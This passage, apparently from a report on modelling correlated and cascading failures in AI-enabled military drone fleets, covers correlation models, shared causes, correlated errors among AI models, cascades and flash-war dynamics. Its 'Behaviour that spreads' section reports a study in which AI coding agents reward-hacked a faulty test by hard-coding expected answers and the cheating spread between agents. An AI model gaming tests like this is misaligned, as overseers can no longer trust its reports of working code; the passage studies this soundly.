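| Common shock | About 11 lost | Practically none | 1% (about 900) |
| Beta-binomial | None lost, on 81% of missions | 4% | 1.1% |

Two models with the same average and correlation can therefore predict different losses on the worst days. The beta-factor model suits a single dependency whose failure disables every platform, and it needs only one extra parameter, which helps when data are scarce. The common-shock model is better when the modeller can name the fault and make a reasonable guess at how many platforms it would disable. The beta-binomial suits conditions that vary by degrees, such as weather, dust or jamming strength, and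 the modeller can fit it to mission-by-mission losses. It would be a poor choice for a software fault that either occurs or doesn't, because the simulation would produce many medium-sized losses that never happen in reality.

Nuclear regulators have failure records, which they usually analyse with the alpha-factor model. Each factor, α_k, is the share of failure events in which exactly k components of a group failed together. If 100 recorded failure events in a four-drone flight included six in which exactly two drones failed, α₂ would be 0.06. This works for small groups, but a swarm of 1,000 drones would need 1,000 factors.

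The nuclear records also show that complete failures are uncommon. US plants had 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020, of which 69 were complete, according to figures in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The beta-factor assumption that every component fails would have been wrong for about five in six of these events. The likelihood of a multiple failure also varied by cause. In the estimates analysts start from before adding data on a particular component, environmental causes such as heat, vibration or debris were two to three times as likely as average to disable several components at once, while faults internal to a component were about half as likely as average to do so.

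Common-cause events in those plants fell from about 33 a year to about 3, which leaves less data, and Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become harder to make. A new drone fleet has far less history, and its missions may not have been varied enough to trigger a shared fault.

With so little data, it is better to represent a known dependency directly than to include it in ρ. Ma and colleagues draw this distinction for digital control systems. If redundant copies of a program fail together because of the same hidden error, a statistical model may be the best available. If one digital system controls several pumps, the analyst should write that dependency into the model's logic. The satellite network already has its own variable, so ρ only has to cover shared causes that nobody has identified.

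### The effective number

A quick way to judge how much safety there is in numbers is the effective number:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number is the number of independent platforms whose average result would be as uncertain as that of the N correlated ones. For the 1,000 drones, with ρ at 0.40, it is about 2.5. Buying more drones barely changes it, because it approaches 1/ρ as N grows. A fleet of 10,000 also has an effective number of about 2.5.

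The effective number is useful for testing the claim that losses in a large fleet will average out, and for systems that vote or pool their estimates, such as several classifiers deciding whether a vehicle is hostile. It is easily misread as a measure of how much work the fleet can do. The 1,000 drones can do far more than two or three could, since about 989 of them are working on 99 missions out of 100. The effective number also does not give the odds of disaster. Two independent drones with a 2 percent failure rate would both fail on one mission in 2,500, but the example fleet loses nine-tenths of its drones on one in 100.

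### Finding the shared causes

The modeller finds what could fail together by listing what each platform depends on and looking for overlaps. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly defines a common-cause group as components similar enough in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment to have a high potential to fail from the same cause. For AI-enabled platforms, the list should cover at least the seven items below, shown for an invented force of 1,000 drones.

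| | Type A (400) | Type B (300) | Type C (200) | Type D (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Model weights | W1 | W1 | W2 | W3 |
| Training data | Set 1 | Set 1 | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| Sensor | Camera X | Camera Y | Camera X | Radar |
| Satellite network | Network 1 | Network 1 | Network 1 | None |
| Supplier | P | P | Q | R |
| Update channel | P's server | P's server | Q's server | By hand |

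(Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its behaviour.) The largest group of drones from one supplier is the 700 from P, but the largest group with the same training data is 900, because Q trained its model on the same images. Types A and C have the same training data, camera and satellite network, so type C is a weaker backup for type A than it appears. The groups overlap, so the modeller can't assign each drone to a single group and give each group a ρ.

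In the program, each shared item gets one random draw per mission, which decides whether it has a fault that day. The chance that a given drone works is then

(1 − q) × (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × …

with one factor for each fault that has struck something the drone depends on. As before, q is the drone's own failure rate and each g is the chance that the fault disables it. Every shared fault also needs a label, passive or active, because ρ can't distinguish a camera fault that blinds 600 drones from one that makes them see tanks where there are buses.

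A software error is present on every mission, but only some missions trigger it. Two squadrons with identical software but different weather may never trigger it on the same day. The modeller should therefore record the conditions that platforms share, including location, temperature, the date and the time since the last restart, as well as the parts they share.

The table above omits one of the six entries in Ghanem's inventory, the standard people check a system against. This standard may be a written specification or the system's purpose. If the specification is wrong, every product that meets it is wrong in the same way and still passes its tests.

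### Faults that begin in procurement

During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts that Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for long periods without a restart.

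A modeller can treat this as a shared fault with a trigger, because any battery with that software was vulnerable, but only after many hours of continuous operation. A simulation with a constant failure rate would spread the risk evenly over time, while one that tracked running hours would concentrate it in the batteries that had been on alert longest, which could be most of them during a crisis.

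Ding argues that many such accidents originate years before anyone uses the system. Military software projects often follow a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials fix the requirements first and operators try the product only near the end. This can leave crews with confusing controls, hide problems that any user would have noticed, and make known problems too expensive to fix. He cites an estimate, from a study of military aviation mishaps, that people make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions during concept development.

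Ding's cases include the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003; and the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding contrasts these cases with software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers built in short cycles with feedback from users. Four American cases can't establish how often procurement causes accidents, and Ding accepts that human error contributed, but the cases do show that a list of shared causes has to include procurement.

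Confusing controls, like a faulty map, can lead different crews to make the same mistakes. The Army fielded an early Patriot interface even though it was error-prone. An engineering psychologist who had tested it recalled that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings."

Frequent updates remove known faults sooner, but they can also deliver a new fault to every platform overnight, so the update channel belongs in the inventory. Updating a tenth of the fleet first would limit the damage from a new fault, but would leave the old fault in the remaining platforms for longer.

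### How often programs and AI models err together

Engineers of ordinary software had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that different teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

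Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Some were subtle geometric errors, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications and that voting could still be worthwhile.

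*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the same specification with five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where 115 were expected. Many pairs written by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether points fit inside a circle, where many agents had drawn the wrong kind of circle.

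Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. Average failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The gain was uneven, as about 68 percent of the groups never failed and the rest failed about 416 times each on average. Voting had removed the errors that only one program made, but almost none of the errors that programs shared.

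*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share was 24 percent.

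Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which would matter for modelling combat because unusual conditions are common there. Their score was two-thirds higher on edge cases, but this overstates the difference in correlation. The score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which alone would raise it by nearly half. Modellers therefore have some reason to set ρ higher in unfamiliar conditions, but no reliable figure for how much higher.

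Other studies look at judgement instead of code. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Going from 5 copies to 40 did not improve accuracy. The correlation came partly from a late stage of training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, which is a reason to list training methods as well as training data. The questions came from a collection built around popular misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower on other material.

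Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. This figure measures how often wrong answers match, so it is not an estimate of ρ, which concerns how often both models are wrong. Matching errors matter for active failures because drones that misidentify things in the same way would converge on the same wrong target.

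Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A better model may therefore reduce the risk of drones failing together by less than it reduces the error rate. Suppose an upgrade halves a drone's failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent but raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.6. Average losses fall by half, but the chance that two given drones both fail falls by only about a quarter.

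The highest cross-company correlations come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. These figures should not go into a simulation as they stand, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event counts as an error for everyone. If 30 percent of events happen and two people guess at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.77. The models did much better than random guessing, so this effect can't account for the whole result, but the comparison with people is unreliable unless the human figure was calculated in the same way.

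The experiments used exam questions, forecasts and short programs rather than data from weapons systems, and many of the models were small or are now old. The findings apply more directly to language models that play or umpire a wargame. The extreme case of a shared cause of failure there is one model playing both sides.

The mechanism is more likely to carry over to military systems than the numbers are. Systems built from the same specification or data tend to fail on the same problems, and this held for students in the 1980s and for AI agents in 2026. For military systems, ρ could be higher or lower than in these studies. Drones of one type run identical software, so they would all make the same error on the same input, which is a stronger dependence than anything in these studies. But they rarely receive the same input, because each views the battlefield from its own position. A sensible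 modeller would run the simulation with ρ at, say, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Are different vendors enough?

Buying from two vendors is the usual protection against a shared fault. To see what this can achieve at most in the drone example, we can assume that the 1,000 drones are split equally between two vendors and that each half has the same 1 percent chance of a fault that disables 90 percent of it.

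| Per mission | One vendor | Two vendors, nothing shared | Two vendors, half the fault risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing about 900 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Chance of losing about 456 | Practically none | 2% | 1% |

If the two vendors' systems share no cause of failure, losing about 900 drones becomes a hundred times less likely, but a loss of nearly half the fleet happens twice as often as the larger loss did before. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the remaining 544 drones can do. If half of the risk comes from something both vendors use, such as the same training images, the chance of losing about 900 drones only halves, which leaves it fifty times higher than a planner who assumed independence would estimate.

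The evidence on AI models looks more like the last column. Mixing different models helps, but their errors remain far from independent. Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten models equivalent to 1.4 and 2.2 independent ones respectively. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models raised the benefit of five-way voting from 24 to 44 percent of what independent errors would give.

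Whether two models come from the same vendor is a weak predictor of how often they make the same errors. On the leaderboard where models shared 60 percent of their wrong answers, Kim and colleagues estimate that coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A formal model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that small differences in how developers work also do little to reduce shared errors.

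In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) argue that counting providers or model families reveals little about whether systems will fail together. They propose measuring diversity directly, using file compression. If two models' answers contain the same patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than separately. They applied this measure to the answers that 38 models from 20 providers gave to ordinary chat prompts, then checked whether it predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

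Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from random groups of similar accuracy. The study did not compare single-vendor groups with mixed ones, so it is not a direct test of buying from several vendors. But with 20 providers to draw on, most random groups would already have been mixed, and choosing for diversity still removed some shared errors. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain was small partly because the available models were so alike.

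Adding a second vendor may not remove errors that come from shared training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by the data. Retraining on the same data can fix the first kind but not the second, because if the data contain no example of something, every model trained on them may have the same blind spot. Suppose a type of ambulance appears in one battlefield image in 10,000. A random set of 20,000 images has a 14 percent chance of containing none, and two vendors who license that set will both have the gap. Reducing the chance to 1 percent takes about 46,000 images.

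A different kind of safeguard may help more than adding a second vendor. Ghanem points out that, for the types of error they cover, fixed rules and formal proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots. A drone might have a hard-coded boundary outside which its weapons will not fire, whatever its targeting model has identified. The inventory should still list the boundary separately, because it depends on position data that a whole fleet may get from the same satellites.

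## Representing failures that spread

A shared fault can disable many platforms at once, whereas a cascade starts with one failure and takes time to spread, so people may be able to stop it partway. One failure can cause another through overload, when the surviving platforms take on a lost platform's work, or through false information, when one platform's error enters the battlefield picture they all use. Automated systems on opposing sides can also trigger each other. Each mechanism needs its own model, though a single number gives a first estimate of how far a cascade might go.

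### The branching rule

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure leads to R others, which lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes R further failures on average, an R of 0.5 gives an average of 2 failures in total, counting the original, and an R of 0.9 gives 10. Above 1 the total has no limit, and the whole fleet is at risk.

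Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. When R is 0.9, about 41 percent of first failures cause no others, while a few lead to dozens. When R is 1.5, the spread still dies out early in about 42 percent of cases, and in the rest it reaches roughly 58 percent of a large fleet. A few trials in which one failure stayed isolated therefore don't show that R is safely below 1.

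R is also the share of all failures that an earlier failure caused, so investigators can estimate it from records. If they trace 60 of 200 failures to an earlier one, R is about 0.3. To do this, they need to know the order in which platforms failed, which pooled totals don't include. A failure correlation ρ fitted to losses from past missions already includes any cascades on those missions, so adding a cascade model would count them twice and overstate the danger.

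### Overload

Suppose ten radio relays each carry 80 messages per second and have a capacity of 100. If two fail and the other eight share their traffic equally, each of the eight carries 100, exactly its limit. A third failure would leave seven relays with about 114 each, so all seven would fail. A constant R would describe this network badly, because the first two failures cause no others and the third causes seven. The program should track each relay's load instead.

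Modellers often assume that all surviving nodes share a failed node's load equally, because this makes the mathematics manageable. *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (2026) uses this assumption for analysis, but also simulates a local rule under which only the failed node's neighbours take its load. The choice of rule can matter more than the amount of spare capacity. If the ten relays form a ring and each can pass traffic only to the relays on either side, the first failure gives both neighbours a load of 120, and the whole ring fails.

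With equal load sharing, a larger network is safer if relays fail independently. A network of a hundred relays with the same loads can lose 20 without collapsing. If each relay has a 10 percent chance of failing independently, the ten-relay network collapses 7 percent of the time and the hundred-relay network less than 0.1 percent. But a shared fault that disabled 30 percent of the relays would bring down either network.

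Operators can also stop an overload by dropping some of the load. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) calculates the least load that a network must leave unserved after several nodes fail together. In the relay example, the seven remaining relays can carry 700 of the original 800, so dropping an eighth of the traffic lets the rest get through. A model that forces the remaining relays to accept all the traffic will exaggerate the collapse, while one with perfect load shedding assumes that the relays detect the failure in time.

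A platform can also take on extra work without failing. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulated four drones collecting data from ground sensors and removed one halfway through. The other three took over its sensors, and the average age of the data rose from 2.93 to 3.82, or about 30 percent, without any group of sensors going unvisited for too long. The scheduling program registered immediately which drone was lost. With a delay, that drone's sensors would have gone unvisited for longer, so the modeller should set the detection delay explicitly.

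### Networks that depend on each other

Drones may relay messages for a group of boats that recharge them. If a boat fails, the drones that depend on it soon have to land, and the boats that relied on those drones lose contact. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) provided the standard model of this kind of failure, using power stations and the computers that control them as the example.

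The model pairs every node in network A with a node in network B. If either member of a pair fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected piece of its own network. The calculation starts by removing some nodes from A at random, along with their partners in B. This breaks B into pieces, and the nodes outside its largest piece fail, along with their partners in A. That breaks A further, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

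For randomly connected networks in which each node has four links on average, their equations give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Practically none |

A single network degrades gradually until about 75 percent of its nodes have failed. The interdependent pair looks only slightly worse at first, then collapses entirely when losses reach between 38 and 39 percent. Even with no initial losses, a single random network needs an average of just over 1 link per node to hold together, while each of two interdependent networks needs about 2.45.

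That threshold is sharp only in very large networks. Buldyrev and colleagues show that in smaller networks the same losses destroy the system in some runs but not in others, so someone modelling 50 drones needs many runs and should report how often the system collapses.

The pairing is also stricter than most military dependence. A drone might have several places to recharge, or enough battery to finish its task without recharging. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the analysis to networks that depend on each other only in part, which is usually the better starting point. The model also treats a node outside the main group as failed. An armed drone cut off from its swarm may keep flying and firing under its lost-link behaviour, so the program should simulate that behaviour instead of deleting the drone.

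### What the swarm studies assume

*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 458 papers on drone reliability published between 2015 and July 2024. Network disconnection was the threat those papers discussed most, and many of the proposed remedies concern how a damaged swarm can reconnect.

In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (April 2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues trained a control program on simulated swarms of 20 drones, then used it without further training on damaged swarms of up to 500. Each drone acts on what it can observe nearby, moving towards separated groups while avoiding collisions. On average, the swarms reconnected in 24 percent less time than with the best competing method.

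Lin and colleagues state their assumptions, and several rule out a cascade. All the damage happens in one event before recovery begins. The survivors know the last positions of the failed drones and share a reference point for regrouping. Two drones can communicate whenever they are within a fixed distance, so there are no persistent random outages. These assumptions are a reasonable way to isolate the problem of reconnecting, but a modeller can't use the result to predict how a swarm would fare while the damage continued.

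If new losses strike a swarm every 20 minutes on average and reconnecting takes five minutes, there is a 22 percent chance that another loss will interrupt the recovery. Under some earlier recovery methods, a drone moves to replace a lost one, and Lin and colleagues note that repeated moves can set off further moves and leave areas uncovered. A modeller who borrows a recovery time from such a study should at least rerun the study with a second loss partway through the recovery and with errors in the last known positions.

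Other studies represent more of the dependencies. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality-Based Dynamic Topology Optimization for Enhancing Aerial-Marine Swarm Resilience*, use three connected layers for a swarm of drones and boats: the radios, the vehicles and the equipment they carry. Losing a vehicle removes its radio and equipment too, and a vehicle whose links have all gone also drops out. The chance that a link fails rises with distance, according to

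P = 1 − e^(−(d/d₀)ⁿ)

where d is the distance between vehicles, d₀ a reference distance, and n a number that is 2 in open space and higher in cluttered surroundings. Suppose three vehicles are in a line in open space, with gaps of half of d₀. A message from one end to the other gets through 61 percent of the time by way of the middle vehicle. If that vehicle is lost and the outer two have to communicate directly, the figure falls to 37 percent. This is a cascade in slow motion, since every loss makes the remaining links less reliable. But Huang and colleagues keep the underlying network fixed from one phase of the mission to the next, while a real swarm would change shape as it moved and took losses.

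### False information in a shared picture

A platform that breaks down stops contributing to the shared picture of the battlefield, but one that makes a mistake may keep contributing, and others then act on the mistake. In April 2003, as Scharre recounts, a Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would fire at any active threat. The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft. Scharre argues that people's ability to halt the system quickly kept such incidents from multiplying.

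If the battery had automatically shared the false track with others, the branching rule would apply. If each recipient passes a report to six others and each of those accepts it 15 percent of the time, R is 0.9 and the error usually dies out. At 20 percent, R is 1.2 and the error may reach roughly a third of a large network. To represent this spread, the program needs a separate record of which reports each platform has accepted.

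Each report also needs a label for its original source. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a vehicle is hostile, and a drone's sensor is nine times as likely to report it as hostile if it is than if it isn't. After one such report, the chance is 69 percent. If a second drone merely repeats the report and the system counts it as new evidence, the chance appears to be 95 percent. The platforms have then become much more confident in what may be one sensor's error.

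Platforms may also reach conflicting conclusions. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) opens with a fictional scenario set in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like a tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers to check and strike it. One identifies it as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with high confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from referring the decision to a person, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move. CNAS concludes that the risks of a team of autonomous systems are not simply the sum of each platform's risks. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, make the same point about software agents, which can be safe individually but unsafe in combination.

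The scenario is an illustration, so it can't show how often such disagreements would happen, but it does show that a model needs a rule for what the team does when its members disagree. Suppose each munition misidentifies a friendly vehicle as an enemy 5 percent of the time and correctly identifies an enemy tank 90 percent of the time, independently of the other. If either can attack alone, they attack a friendly vehicle almost 10 percent of the time and an enemy tank 99 percent of the time. If both must agree, the figures fall to 0.25 percent and 81 percent. Requiring agreement would protect friendly vehicles less if the munitions tended to make the same errors together, or if each saw the other's classification before making its own, since one error could then cause the other.

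### Does a mixed swarm fare better?

In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) review work on mixed swarms and report that these are generally more resilient than uniform ones when designers combine the vehicle types appropriately. They argue that a mixed swarm is less exposed to shared faults and has more ways to adapt, for instance by reassigning roles.

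One way to measure a swarm's resilience is to divide its performance under each type of failure by its normal performance, then average the results. This is easy to calculate but can hide the worst case. A swarm that keeps 70 percent of its performance under each of three failures scores 0.7, and so does one that keeps 90 percent under two of them and 30 percent under the third. The average includes failures that happen together only if the modeller adds the combination as a separate type of failure. The score is also relative to each swarm's own normal performance, so a mixed swarm could score higher than a uniform one while accomplishing less.

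Diversity can also cause problems. The two munitions in the CNAS scenario disagree partly because they come from different makers, and identical ones might have agreed (though perhaps on the wrong answer). Specialisation also creates weak points. Joshi and colleagues show a simulation in which one fixed-wing aircraft manages communications for three small drones surveying a city. Losing that aircraft could cut off all three drones unless another aircraft can take over.

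Buldyrev and colleagues found that a few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random losses but make interdependent networks more fragile than evenly connected ones, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner. On this evidence, a mix of types helps when they can replace each other and hurts when each needs the others to function. A modeller can test which applies by removing one whole type at a time.

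### Behaviour that spreads

AI agents (language models that carry out tasks using software tools) can also pick up misconduct from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents could report the faulty test but were told not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the test expected.

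For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12 percent.

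Copying a neighbour doesn't explain all of this. The planted cheater had six neighbours, but about 20 of a network's other agents (11 percent) cheated. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw no earlier work. The stronger evidence for contagion comes from smaller experiments that changed only what an agent saw. In one, 88 percent of agents copied a cheat even after Vaid removed the label marking it as accepted. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

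These experiments differ considerably from weapons systems. A drone's image classifier, for example, doesn't read its neighbours' code or decide whether to obey an instruction. The tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The networks used a single model, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. One of the other models he tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

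The closer military parallel is a group of language-model agents that plan missions or check targets and share a record of past work. If one skipped a required check and the system accepted the result, others might do the same. A model can represent this active failure by making each agent's chance of breaking a rule depend on what its neighbours did. The 44 percent figure should not go into that model, but the finding is a good reason to try values above zero for that dependence.

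### The flash-war argument

The cascades discussed so far occur within one side's systems. When both sides automate their responses, each side's systems become part of the environment in which the other's operate, and nobody can test the two together beforehand.

The usual comparison is with the stock market, where the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes on 6 May 2010. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the fall briefly erased almost $1 trillion, and prices rebounded within half an hour. US regulators blamed an automated program, which completed in 20 minutes a very large sale that would normally have taken hours, and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Scharre notes that others have disputed this account, and that prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market.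 But he finds broad agreement that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a "flash war", the military equivalent of a financial flash crash, as a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks, set off by an error and too fast for people to interrupt. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that automation could shorten the steps by which an accident escalates. Competition might push militaries towards such a war. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre described an arms race in speed, in which each side automates because it fears being slower, even if it doubts the quality of the machines' decisions. He thought combat too fast for humans to control was perhaps several decades away.

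In a simple model, side A's systems answer each attack with an average of a attacks, and side B's answer with an average of b. After one full exchange, a single attack has led to a × b attacks. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the fighting grows, even though B responds with fewer attacks than it receives. If b is 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the fighting fades. At 1.08, the rate of attack doubles every nine exchanges. That takes three minutes if an exchange lasts 20 seconds and nine hours if it lasts an hour, so the speed of the exchanges determines whether anyone can intervene before the fighting grows, though it doesn't affect whether the fighting would grow without intervention.

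Stock exchanges responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. These haven't prevented sudden falls (they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015), but they give people time to react. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) points out that battlefields have no such mechanism and no referee who can impose one on both armies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has since proposed that militaries build their own circuit breakers, which would automatically restrict AI systems once fighting passed a set intensity.

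In the two-number model, one side's circuit breaker is enough to stop the loop, because the product of the two numbers is zero if either number is zero. But the breaker won't stop attacks that the other side had already planned, and the side that pauses has to absorb them. A fair test should therefore include both an opponent who intends to attack and one whose machines are only reacting.

### Why weapons are not trades

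A trading program can place another order in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, but weapons have to travel, they run out, and commanders can keep them away from the enemy. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises this as a contrast between physical warfare, which depends on logistics, and cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed.

Travel time limits how much a fight speeds up when decisions are made faster. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 30 minutes to reach a target 50 kilometres away. Cutting the decision to launch from five minutes to one second shortens the response from 35 minutes to about 30. If the two sides are 500 metres apart, the flight takes 18 seconds, and the same change shortens the response from over five minutes to about 19 seconds. The flash-war argument is therefore much stronger for forces that are close together, such as rival patrols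 in a narrow strait, than for forces separated by a wide border.

Ammunition also limits the length of an automated exchange. If each side has 24 drones with four missiles each, the exchange ends after at most 192 shots unless other forces join in. Separation and limited orders reduce the risk before an exchange starts. Many existing automatic defences only shoot down incoming missiles, which gives the other side's systems less to react to than a strike on a launcher would. These defences can still misidentify an aircraft, as the Patriot did.

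Flight times, limited magazines and distance make an all-out war fought entirely by machines within minutes unlikely. These limits are less reassuring in a crisis, when a few dozen missiles could start a war that people then choose to continue. A simulation of a flash war should include them, because without them it effectively models a stock market, where such physical limits don't apply. It should also count an exchange that stops after 40 shots as a serious outcome.

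## Calculating losses when platforms fail together

Once fighting starts, the number of working platforms on each side determines how many the other side loses. Modellers mostly calculate these losses with Lanchester's equations, which cover continuous fire, or Hughes's, which cover salvos of many missiles arriving at once. Multiplying the size of the fleet by its average reliability is the easy way to allow for malfunctions in either, but it can give a badly wrong answer when the outcome depends on a threshold, such as having enough interceptors to stop an attack.

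### Continuous fire

Let A and B be the numbers of platforms on the two sides, a the rate at which one A platform destroys B platforms, and b the rate at which one B platform destroys A platforms. Then

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

Under the square law, a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins if a × A² is larger than b × B². Doubling the number of platforms makes a force four times as strong, while doubling each platform's rate of destruction only makes it twice as strong.

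The equations are named after the English engineer F. W. Lanchester, but according to *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, had already derived them in 1902 for games at the Naval War College. In one of Chase's examples, two equal fleets of eight ships fight while one ship is temporarily unable to fire. If every ship could fire, the fleets would destroy each other. Instead, the full fleet destroys the other seven ships first and has the equivalent of √(64 − 49), or 3.9, ships left. It then destroys the eighth and finishes with 3.7. A lost command link could keep a ship out of part of a battle in the same way, turning a draw into a clear defeat.

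The square law also assumes that shooters know at once when a target is out of action and switch to another, which takes good communications or a clear view. If both sides fire blindly into an area, doubling a force only doubles its strength. Losing a network can therefore remove much of the advantage of numbers, even if every platform still works.

Hughes notes a broad consensus that the square law fits ground combat data poorly. Defenders on land benefit from terrain and prepared positions, and firepower often pins the enemy down without destroying much. He considers the law better suited to ships, so modellers have less support for applying it to ground robots.

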